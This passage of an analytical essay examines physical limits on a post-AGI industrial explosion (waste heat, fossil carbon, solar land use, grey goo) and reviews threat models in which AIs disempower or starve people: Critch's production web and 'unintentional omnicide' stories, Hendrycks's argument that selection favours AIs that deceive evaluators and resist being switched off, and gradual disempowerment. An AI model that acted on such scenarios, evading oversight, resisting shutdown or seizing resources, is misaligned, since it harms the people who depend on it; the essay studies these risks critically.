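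Chips are probably the hardest case for Binder's model. Data centres make up only half a per cent of output in the central case, and a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing still leaves a doubling time of a year and a half. But nobody knows how much computing an AI worker would need, and the estimate Binder relies on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so the true figure could be more than ten times the central one. Input-output tables also describe industry averages, so they could miss a shortage of one specialised machine. At present a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Binder's model assumes that an industry can expand as fast as others can supply it with equipment, which may not be true when one company holds so much of the knowledge.

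Weak demand could limit how fast machines multiply, because people would not buy a new car every week. Binder argues in reply that bringing everyone in the world to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that rival states could always want more weapons. Weak demand would hardly limit an indifferent AI, since an AI that maximises paperclips, for example, would keep producing them without customers.

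Binder accepts that regulation would slow the growth but doubts that it could stop it. A country that banned the robots would fall behind any country that allowed them, and the temptation would be permanent, so eventually "someone would say yes." In Binder's view, slow adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years, which is little compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The input-output tables provide no evidence for these political claims. Governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies for decades, and the small number of advanced chip factories would make a ban easier to enforce.

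The result would therefore change little even if the assumed price of robots or quality of copper ore were badly wrong. But it would fail if machines could not take over nearly all the work of making machines, including repairs and odd jobs. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to AGI, and the robots the article describes can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The result would also fail if the people or AIs in control chose not to reinvest, or if others prevented them. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder has made a good case that, given full automation, material shortages and ordinary building times would not limit growth to a few per cent a year.

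### Who directs the machines

The danger from fast growth depends on who or what directs the machines. Fast growth is not itself a sign of misalignment, since machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, they could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American.

Even if people kept control, only a few of them might have it. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their governments. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. If economies doubled every year, a two-year lead would also give one country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival.

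If a misaligned AI directed the machines, they would serve whatever goal it had. The calculation of the Von Neumann rate assumes that the economy produces nothing for people to consume. Binder uses this rate as a mathematical upper limit, since any real society would want to eat, but an AI that gave no weight to people could run the economy this way. Producing food for people would use resources that the AI could put toward its own goal.

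Fast growth also makes more goals dangerous, because it would give even an AI with a short deadline a reason to expand. If its factories could double every year, an AI with only five years to make paperclips would make about three times as many by spending the first four years building factories as it would by making paperclips the whole time.

People would also have less time to correct a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reassuring result about regularly updating an AI's objective holds only if the world doesn't change too fast for people to react. If industry doubled every year, a government that took three years to notice a problem, agree on a response and enforce it would face an industry about 8 times as large as when the problem began. If it doubled every six months, the industry would be about 64 times as large.

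## What the Earth could bear before people and ecosystems failed

The Earth probably could not support people alongside an industry that had doubled ten times. The first thing to fail would depend mainly on the machines' energy source. Nuclear power or fossil fuels would overheat the planet. Solar power would add less heat but take up so much land that people might starve first.

### The heat balance

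The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). All the energy that machines use finally becomes heat, and the Earth has to radiate this waste heat too. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express the balance for an average square metre of the surface as

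S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by 4 averages the sunlight over the whole globe, including the night side. Q is waste heat, T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect.

Sunlight contributes 238 watts per square metre. People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, which is a continuous 2 × 10¹³ watts. That comes to only 0.04 watts per square metre, or one part in 6,000 of the absorbed sunlight. If q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature without waste heat is 288 K (15°C), the equation becomes

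T = 288 × (1 + q)^(1/4)

The following table shows what happens as energy use doubles, if all of it adds new heat and nothing else about the climate changes.

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 0.017% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 8.5% | 6°C |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 68% | 40°C |
| 13 | 135% | 69°C |
| 14 | 270% | 112°C |

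Waste heat therefore reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings. The extra 2.5 watts per square metre would be close to the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for the greenhouse gases people have added so far. The surface reaches 84°C after thirteen doublings and boiling point after 13.4.

Balbi and Lingam collect several estimates of how much warming life could stand. In one set of ecological models, a rapid rise of about 6°C was enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species that could tolerate the heat lost others they depended on. A rise of 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C of warming, the upper atmosphere would become so moist that the planet could lose much of its water to space. The danger to people and ecosystems therefore begins at around nine or ten doublings, well before boiling.

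This calculation treats the planet as having one temperature and leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. Climate scientists expect roughly 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps just under 4 watts per square metre. At that rate, six doublings of energy use would eventually cause about 2°C of warming instead of 0.8°C, and the more dangerous levels would come at least one doubling of energy use sooner than in the table. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe. For the same waste heat, the formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

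More efficient machines would not change the answer much. If they did the same work with a tenth of the energy, industry could double only about three more times before it gave off the same amount of heat.

### Boiling the oceans

People would die long before the oceans boiled away. The oceans contain about 1.36 × 10²¹ kg of water at an average of roughly 4°C. Heating each kilogram to its boiling point takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million, so boiling away the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. At the present rate of energy use, humanity would need nearly six million years to supply this much heat, even if none of it escaped.

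A much larger industry would still need a long time to boil the oceans away. After 13.4 doublings, waste heat would be 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, but a planet at boiling point would radiate all of it, leaving none to make steam. One more doubling would leave a surplus of 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough to boil the oceans away in about 500 years. (This ignores the rising pressure of the steam, which would raise the boiling point.) Even heating all the water to boiling point would take about 80 years at that rate, although the surface would warm sooner than the depths.

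The oceans would also delay less extreme warming, so an industry that doubled every year could grow large enough to be fatal before temperatures had risen enough to show it.

### Fuel, and what burning it would do

Fuel would not run out soon enough to prevent dangerous warming. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 640,000 exajoules, nearly all of it coal. That would last a thousand years at the present rate of use, but only about nine and a half years if use doubled every year. After that, machines would need another energy source, such as fusion. Seawater contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use, with more than twenty million times as much energy as those four fuels combined.

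Burning fossil fuels would also add carbon dioxide, which keeps trapping heat long after the fuel is burned. If the present mix of fuels stayed the same while energy use doubled every year, after six years industry would have emitted about as much carbon as the air now contains. Some of it would dissolve in the sea, but if it all stayed in the air, it would trap more heat than an industry that size would release as waste heat. Slower growth would make carbon dioxide even more important relative to waste heat, because industry would burn more fuel before reaching a given size.

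Coal alone contains 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). That is twenty to forty times as much as the atmosphere held in 2000. If even half the lower amount stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise more than tenfold and the planet would eventually warm by roughly 10°C. An AI that burned fossil fuels to grow as fast as possible might therefore make much of the Earth uninhabitable before waste heat alone did.

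### Solar power and farmland

Solar panels add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. If panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and turn 20% into electricity replace a field that reflects 20%, the Earth absorbs an extra half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A typical nuclear plant releases about three. In a bright desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, the same panels would add more than one unit of heat per unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam also consider the limiting case in which panels cover the whole planet and reflect nothing. The Earth would then be about 27°C hotter.

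The advantage also disappears if the panels are in orbit and beam their power down. This brings energy to the Earth that would otherwise have missed it, and heats the planet just as nuclear power does.

For panels on the ground, land would be the tighter limit. A solar park produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. Supplying all the energy people now use would take about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. After three doublings of energy use, the panels would need 16 million square kilometres, about as much as all the world's cropland. After five, they would need 64 million, more than all cropland and pasture combined (about 48 million). Electricity does the work of two or three times as much fuel, so energy use may have to double about once more to reach each of these areas.

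The machines could also pack the panels together. Freitas estimates that 30%-efficient collectors covering all the Earth's land could supply 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 40 watts per square metre. At that density, panels would cover an area equal to all farmland after six to seven doublings and all land after about eight.

An AI might put its first solar panels in hot deserts, which are sunnier than farmland and cover about 20 million square kilometres. But if its energy use doubled every year, it would need as much land again within a year of filling the deserts, and flat, accessible farmland would be an obvious place to find it. The deserts would therefore delay the loss of farmland only briefly. This is a strong reason to think that an AI could starve people by taking the sunlight their crops need, without ever making the planet too hot for them.

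### Water, oxygen and poisons

People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and rain renews perhaps ten times that. If withdrawals grew in step with industry, they would exceed the whole renewable supply after industry had doubled three or four times. The machines could desalinate seawater instead, and replacing all present withdrawals would take less than a tenth of present energy use. A shortage of fresh water would therefore do little to slow the machines, but it would harm people, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to supply farms or towns.

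Oxygen is much more plentiful, with about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kg in the atmosphere. Freitas calculates that burning every living thing on Earth would use up only 0.5% of it. Burning all the coal would use up 2 to 5%, which people could easily tolerate. If all photosynthesis stopped, the oxygen would last for thousands of years, and people would run out of food long before then.

Pollution has no single limit because each pollutant behaves differently, but fine soot and dust give some idea of the scale. The average person now breathes air with about 30 micrograms of these particles per cubic metre, which already contributes to millions of deaths a year. If industry doubled five times and this pollution grew in step, the concentration would reach nearly 1,000 micrograms, about the level in Delhi on its worst days. Filters can remove most particles cheaply, but an AI indifferent to people's health would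 install them only where the dust harmed machines.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

All of this assumes an industry of mines, power stations and factories. Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, analysed a much faster process, in which microscopic robots of a kind nobody has built would use living things as raw material for copies of themselves. He calls this ecophagy, or eating the ecology, though it is popularly known as "grey goo".

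He estimates that the smallest workable robot would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the copying, a single robot's descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. Robots blown by the wind from one place would take weeks to spread across the globe, but releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would reduce that time to 40 minutes. Shortages of elements such as sulphur, which is scarce in living things, might slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

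Heat is a more serious obstacle. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of robots releases 100 million joules, and uses the same fourth-power law to calculate how fast they could work at a given temperature. To limit the warming of the Earth to about 4°C, the robots would need about 20 months. They would then release about 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times present human energy use, which is again about nine doublings. Working faster would make them hotter, and if they boiled or burned the plants and animals they were using, they would destroy their raw material. Even at boiling point, the last round of copying would take about 12 days.

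The figure of 20 months is rough. It assumes that all living matter becomes robots, but Freitas says elsewhere that only the carbon, about 23% by weight, would be useful. Allowing for this would cut the time to a few months. The figure also depends heavily on the robots wasting energy as heat. A design that released a thousandth of the heat could finish a thousand times faster, but Freitas knew of no such design.

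Freitas also considered robots that do not start by consuming living things. Airborne robots that built copies of themselves from carbon in the air could block out the Sun about two days after the first was released, with dimming going from 1% to complete darkness in three and a half hours. Solar-powered robots multiplying on bare rock would take at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life on Earth.

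He concludes that people could detect all of these attacks early enough to stop them, for instance by using satellites to watch for hot spots. This depends on the defenders having prepared equally good technology in advance. His conclusion would be much less reassuring if the robots belonged to a misaligned superintelligence that had already taken control of the satellites.

His numbers also suggest that an AI might have little use for living things as materials. Seawater holds about 35 times as much carbon as the whole biosphere, and carbonate rocks hold thousands of times as much. Burning all life on Earth would release about 10²³ joules, an amount the Earth absorbs from the Sun in less than ten days. An AI that planned to stay on Earth would find the land under a forest more useful than the forest itself.

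### Today's data centres and a 6.5-year countdown

AI's present energy use is tiny by comparison. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 billion watts, or about 0.3% of all the energy people use. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and says shortages of chips, grid connections and other equipment make much faster growth less likely in the near term.

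Three papers from 2026 nevertheless warn that AI is bringing the Earth close to its thermodynamic limits. The first, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), argues that growing computation will run up against the Earth's limited capacity to get rid of heat. The paper is right that computers turn electricity into heat, and that nuclear and fossil power add heat in a way that solar and wind power mostly do not. But it gives the limit only as a symbol in an equation, without a value. It also describes the Earth's heat outlet as working near its maximum capacity, which is misleading. A warmer Earth radiates more heat, so the limit depends on how much warming people and ecosystems can stand.

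Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that heat will cross a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years. They put the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates, at 1.36 watts per square metre, which adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. They take the Earth to be 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of global warming, and estimate that warming it by that much requires 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Dividing this by the heat added each year gives about 6.5 years.

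The arithmetic is correct, but heat from AI has almost no effect on the countdown. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance, which is about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 12,500 times the power that data centres use. If every data centre shut down today, the loss of their heat would lengthen the countdown by about four and a half hours. Counting the heat lost at power stations might triple that figure. All human energy use equals about 3% of the imbalance. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) similarly reports that, over the past two decades, the ocean has absorbed about eighteen times as much energy each year as people use.

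Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is a minor factor now, but suggest that rapid growth in computing might shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do this, AI would have to release, on average, ten to twenty times as much energy as all of humanity now uses, starting immediately. No forecast of data-centre construction comes near that. Data centres' carbon emissions matter more than their heat, but the IEA expects these emissions to be only about 2% of the electricity sector's total in 2035.

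The world may reach the threshold even sooner than they say. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. But 1.5°C is a political target, chosen because risks grow as the planet warms, and ecosystems will not all collapse as soon as the world passes it. The countdown is a reasonable warning about climate change, but its stated cause is wrong.

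Nachtrieb and Smith, of the MIT Sloan School of Management and the rocket company Blue Origin, calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years. Their result matches a starting temperature of about 255 K, the Earth's apparent temperature from space. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K, with the present greenhouse effect, it would take about 62 years.

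The growth rate is a bigger problem than this correction. They take 15%, their figure for recent growth in AI's energy demand, and apply it to all human energy use. They also attribute 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 to AI, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that figure for all data centres, many of which run ordinary websites and business software. If energy use grew at 15% a year only in data centres, the Earth's surface would take about a century to reach boiling point.

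In their simulation, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion plants then keep growing until the sea's deuterium runs out in 2200. This is strange because, by their own formula, the surface would have boiled long before then. They list things that might slow growth first, such as expensive electricity and a shortage of training data. Still, their main mathematical point is right: under exponential growth, even an enormous stock of energy lasts a surprisingly short time. The result is best read as showing why 15% growth cannot continue for a century on Earth, not as a forecast that it will.

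### Would the machines destroy themselves?

A superintelligence seems unlikely to wreck the planet it runs on. Bacteria in a dish may poison themselves with their own waste, but an AI that can plan would see the danger and stop. This is a good objection to any story in which the AI carelessly boils the oceans. The same foresight would protect people for as long as the AI depended on them. AI depends on people today because data centres would not run for long without human engineers and a working power grid.

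Once machines can maintain themselves, they won't need crops or drinking water, and they can work in air that would kill a person. Heat would also harm them less. Power stations would lose some efficiency, which depends on how much hotter their steam is than their surroundings. For steam at 800 K, the theoretical maximum is 64% today and would be 59% if the Earth were 42°C hotter. Cooling computers would also be harder and more expensive, but many chips already run at 80°C or more. An AI acting purely in its own interest might therefore stop well short of boiling the oceans but still heat the Earth far beyond the 12°C of warming that could make much of it uninhabitable for people.

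An AI with enough fusion power could also keep the planet cool by shading it from the Sun. A watt of waste heat warms the Earth as much as a watt of absorbed sunlight, so blocking sunlight would make room for more waste heat. If the AI blocked all sunlight, it could use about 6,000 times as much energy as people do now without raising the average temperature. Its machines could keep running, but every plant would die without light.

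The forum post *Prediction* argues that an uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth's surface into a giant computer, and that the heat would make biological life nearly impossible. A commenter replied that computers work best when cold and that a sphere is the worst shape for losing heat, so the AI would do better to put its computers in orbit around the Sun. The author agreed that orbit might be best in the long run but thought the AI would use the Earth's surface first.

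An AI that moved most of its industry off the planet after that industry had doubled two or three times might leave people with enough food and a tolerable climate. If it waited until the Earth was too crowded or too hot for machines, people would probably already be dead.

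## How competing AIs could exhaust shared resources without intending it

Several AIs, or companies run by AIs, could together use up the land and water people depend on, without any one of them controlling the planet or intending that result. This might happen even if each served its owner fairly well. The problem arises with any commons, a shared resource that users can exhaust, because each user keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the damage.

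### Four companies and a lake

Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. When it contains S tonnes, the stock grows each year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000)

The lake's fish stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, adding 100 tonnes a year, because a nearly empty lake has few fish to breed and a full one has no room for more. Four companies fish the lake at no cost, and each decides what share of the stock to catch every year. They do best as a group if each takes 5%, which keeps the stock at 500 tonnes and gives each company 25 tonnes a year indefinitely.

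But any of them can increase its catch by taking a larger share of the stock. If one company raises its share to 12.5%, the stock settles at about 312 tonnes. That company now lands 39 tonnes a year, 14 more than before, while the others land fewer than 16 each, a combined loss of 28. The others have the same incentive to raise their shares. The companies stop adjusting only when each takes 8% of a stock of 200 tonnes, which gives each of them 16 tonnes a year instead of 25.

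More companies make this worse, because each bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. With n companies, the stock settles at 1,000/(n + 1) tonnes.

| Companies | Stock if each chooses alone (tonnes) | Yearly catch of each | Yearly catch of each if all held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 333 | 44 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 16 | 25 |
| 9 | 100 | 4 | 11 |
| 19 | 50 | 1 | 5 |

These companies aren't stupid or impatient. They know exactly how fish breed and care only about their catch in the long run, so more intelligence would help them only if it helped them to reach an agreement and enforce it. People often manage this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared a Nobel prize in 2009 for her work on communities that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations, usually by watching one another and punishing cheats. (Researchers have also had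 language models play games of this kind.)

Fast economic growth can ruin the lake even without competition. The fish population never grows by more than 40% a year. A company that owned the whole lake but could double its money every year by building factories would earn more by catching all the fish at once and investing the proceeds. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark used this reasoning to explain why whalers might find it profitable to hunt a slow-breeding species to extinction. If machines could double in number every year, the same reasoning would apply to almost everything that grows.

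The model also assumes that the companies want fish, which gives all four a reason to negotiate a treaty that limits fishing. Machines that needed the lake only for cooling water would gain nothing from protecting the fish.

### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how a whole economy might come to treat people as such machines would treat the fish. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calls the result a production web. It develops in stages:

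1. Companies buy software that manages staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their own work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another because they negotiate so quickly. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can eventually run without any input from outside.
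3. Software and robots replace almost all the human workers in these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its sector. Its true objective lies in a large, opaque network that developers trained to produce good business results in the early days.
5. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts can find no harm to punish, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers benefit.
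6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually deplete or destroy arable land, drinking water and oxygen, until people can't survive.

The last stage is more convincing for farmland, which solar panels could cover fairly soon, than for oxygen, which would last long after people had starved.

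Critch also tells a faster version, in which automated organisations win people over with free houses and then cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. At that rate, one factory would become 13 billion in 13 days. This is far faster than even optimistic estimates of how quickly machines could multiply, but the slower version doesn't depend on such rapid growth.

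### Why fixing one company might not be enough

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or decline. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

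Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, Critch argues, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not stop the production web, because others will take over its part.

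In the lake example, one responsible company can achieve little alone. If one of the four companies goes back to taking 5%, and the other three then do what suits them best, they each raise their share from 8% to 8.75%. The stock recovers only from 200 tonnes to 219, and the responsible company loses about a third of its catch.

Critch wants researchers to work on aligning individual AIs and also on ways to reduce the pressure to compete, such as better methods for companies and countries to bargain with one another.

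### Would an AI that served its owners let them starve?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thought the story didn't work if the AIs really served their owners. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI was trying to benefit the shareholders. He argued that an AI chief executive trying to help them would explain to the board where things were heading. If food became desperately short, it would work as hard to secure food as other companies worked to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story are simply misaligned, and that the obvious remedy is to align them.

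Critch answered that the owners might give up control one step at a time. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may even forbid one.

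Part of this disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. Christiano would apply the word to an AI that kept the board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wanted. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. His warning about accumulating errors is fair, but it assumes that nobody corrects them along the way.

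They also disagree about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on human welfare, while everyone else reinvests 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that group's share of it will have fallen by only about a third (Christiano's own rougher figure was a half). On these numbers, competition would take an extremely long time to eliminate those who care about people. It would be much quicker if welfare were expensive. In Binder's example, a country that reinvested only half its output fell far behind within two years.

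Providing for human welfare would probably cost little, since farming makes up about 4% of the world's output today and would be a much smaller part of a larger economy. But it would require a larger share of land. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land, so a group that protected all of it would give up roughly a tenth of its room to expand. That is a real handicap in a close race, though better farming methods could reduce it.

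Carl Shulman pointed out that very few governments would have to agree. The United States, its allies and China account for most of the world's output. These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell each country's leaders that the leaders themselves were going to die.

Critch replied with a story of two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares more about efficiency grows inside one of them. Each change it makes is too small for the leaders to call an emergency meeting, but together the changes put that culture ahead, and its rival copies them. Christiano asked what advantage the faction would have over people who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch suggested that people who care only about production find it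 easier to cooperate. But Christiano noted that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors to increase total production would lose out to one that sold them.

There are historical precedents for both views. Governments have avoided nuclear war for 80 years, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have done much worse on climate change, where the damage is slow and those who cause it often suffer least. Christiano and Shulman seem right that honest, capable AIs would make the full production web unlikely, because the people in charge would be among its victims, but their self-interest gives less protection to everyone else.

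### How machines could outbid people for farmland

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story of "unintentional omnicide", in which nearly everybody dies although nobody sets out to kill humanity. Language models take over business correspondence, and then humanoid robots become common assistants. The robots listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to think of them as friends. Some robots argue for their own moral rights because people have trained or asked them to. Governments gradually grant robots the right to earn money, vote and hold office.

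By 2030 robots do almost all valuable work and are the main producers and consumers. People become a minority of both customers and voters. In more and more regions, landowners find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better than crops. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises to levels that harm only humans. People protest but have neither money nor votes, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people starve.

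Some rough prices show how this could happen. A hectare might grow four tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1,000. Covered with solar panels, it would generate about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 at four cents each. The panels cost much more than seed and tractors, but American solar developers already often pay several times the rent farmers do. Most farmland is still farmed because nobody needs that much electricity, and planning rules protect some of the rest.

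An economy of machines might need farmland. If wheat had to earn $35,000 a hectare to compete, it would cost $8,750 a tonne. The 250 kg of grain that can keep an adult alive for a year would cost about $2,200 instead of about $60. Anyone with a reasonable income from shares could pay this, but people who had lost their wages and owned nothing could not. The economist Amartya Sen found that in several famines, including the one in Bengal in 1943, there was food but many people could no longer afford it.

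This problem differs somewhat from the lake because the fields in this story already have owners, who sell to the highest bidder. Economists often recommend that governments protect a commons by giving somebody ownership of it, since an owner has a reason to look after it. Here, secure property rights would protect people who owned enough land or shares but do nothing for the rest, unless the law also reserved some land for food.

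The dates in the story are too early. Soon after 2027, robots make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in its big cities. That would mean about 200,000 robots in a city of ten million people, twice as many as now exist in the world. The more important assumption is that robots can own property and vote. If they could not, their earnings would belong to the people or companies that owned them, and those people would still need food.

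Critch had already written about this route in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), which calls it "industrial dehumanization". The essay describes the process as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", since somebody has to sell the land and automate the companies. Its main proposed solution is global coordination.

### Selection for AIs that spread

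Competition might favour AIs that acquire resources, even if nobody designed them to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution can occur outside biology wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He thinks AIs will meet all three because companies will adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

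Hendrycks expects the AIs that win this competition to have weak constraints. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money. An AI that a company can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one that has become part of everything the company does. He calls the behaviour that competition favours selfish, meaning only that it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others. Lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, even if they have no concept of malice.

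Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads. If copies are exact, the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation is

Cov(w, z)/w̄

where w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is its average, and Cov measures how closely w and z rise and fall together. Suppose half of all AIs cut corners and leave 1.6 copies each, while the careful half leave 1.5. After one generation, 51.6% of AIs cut corners. If they started as only 1% of the population, they would become the majority after about 71 generations. With a new generation every month, that would take six years. A human population would need nearly 1,800 years.

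Under the same equation, careful AIs would leave more copies and the others would die out if customers, insurers and courts made corner-cutting unprofitable. People turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals could breed, and for now people also choose which AIs to copy. Hendrycks replies that people can only choose AIs that appear useful, which may favour AIs that deceive them. How serious this problem is depends on how good AIs are at deception and how well people can test them.

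Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He points out that programmers could read the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, whereas nobody can fully read a modern neural network, and concludes that competition has been eroding safety. Companies did give up transparency for performance, but that doesn't show that selfish AIs spread faster than helpful ones. Selection could also stall if an AI controlled its own copying, because an AI trying to preserve its goals would check its copies for changes. Hendrycks himself says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

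### Gradual disempowerment

Selection and competition might also weaken the institutions that are supposed to control them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need, and voting and consumer choice might not be enough without it.

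The three systems normally keep one another in check. Voters can rein in companies, for example, and journalists can expose governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect the checks to fail together. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes. AIs that produced most news and entertainment could persuade people that none of this mattered.

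The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people steadily lose influence relative to AIs, although they may grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AIs outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that either outcome is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

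Tom Davidson sets out the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People who lose their wages may still own capital, and if AIs own nothing, all income goes to the human owners. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments that oversee them, so they should be able to coordinate, and truthful AIs could warn them in time. Davidson expects AI to concentrate power in a small group. He thinks extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though the alignment problem has been solved.

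Jan Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes exist only because a state enforces them, so everything would depend on whom the state's AIs served. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which still collects money in the King's name although the King has no say in how the government spends it.

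Another participant in that discussion objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. If AIs took power the same way, it would look much more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual slide. The objection holds for kings, but people do sometimes lose influence without violence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of English landowners, who had wealth and connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed most of the new fortunes.

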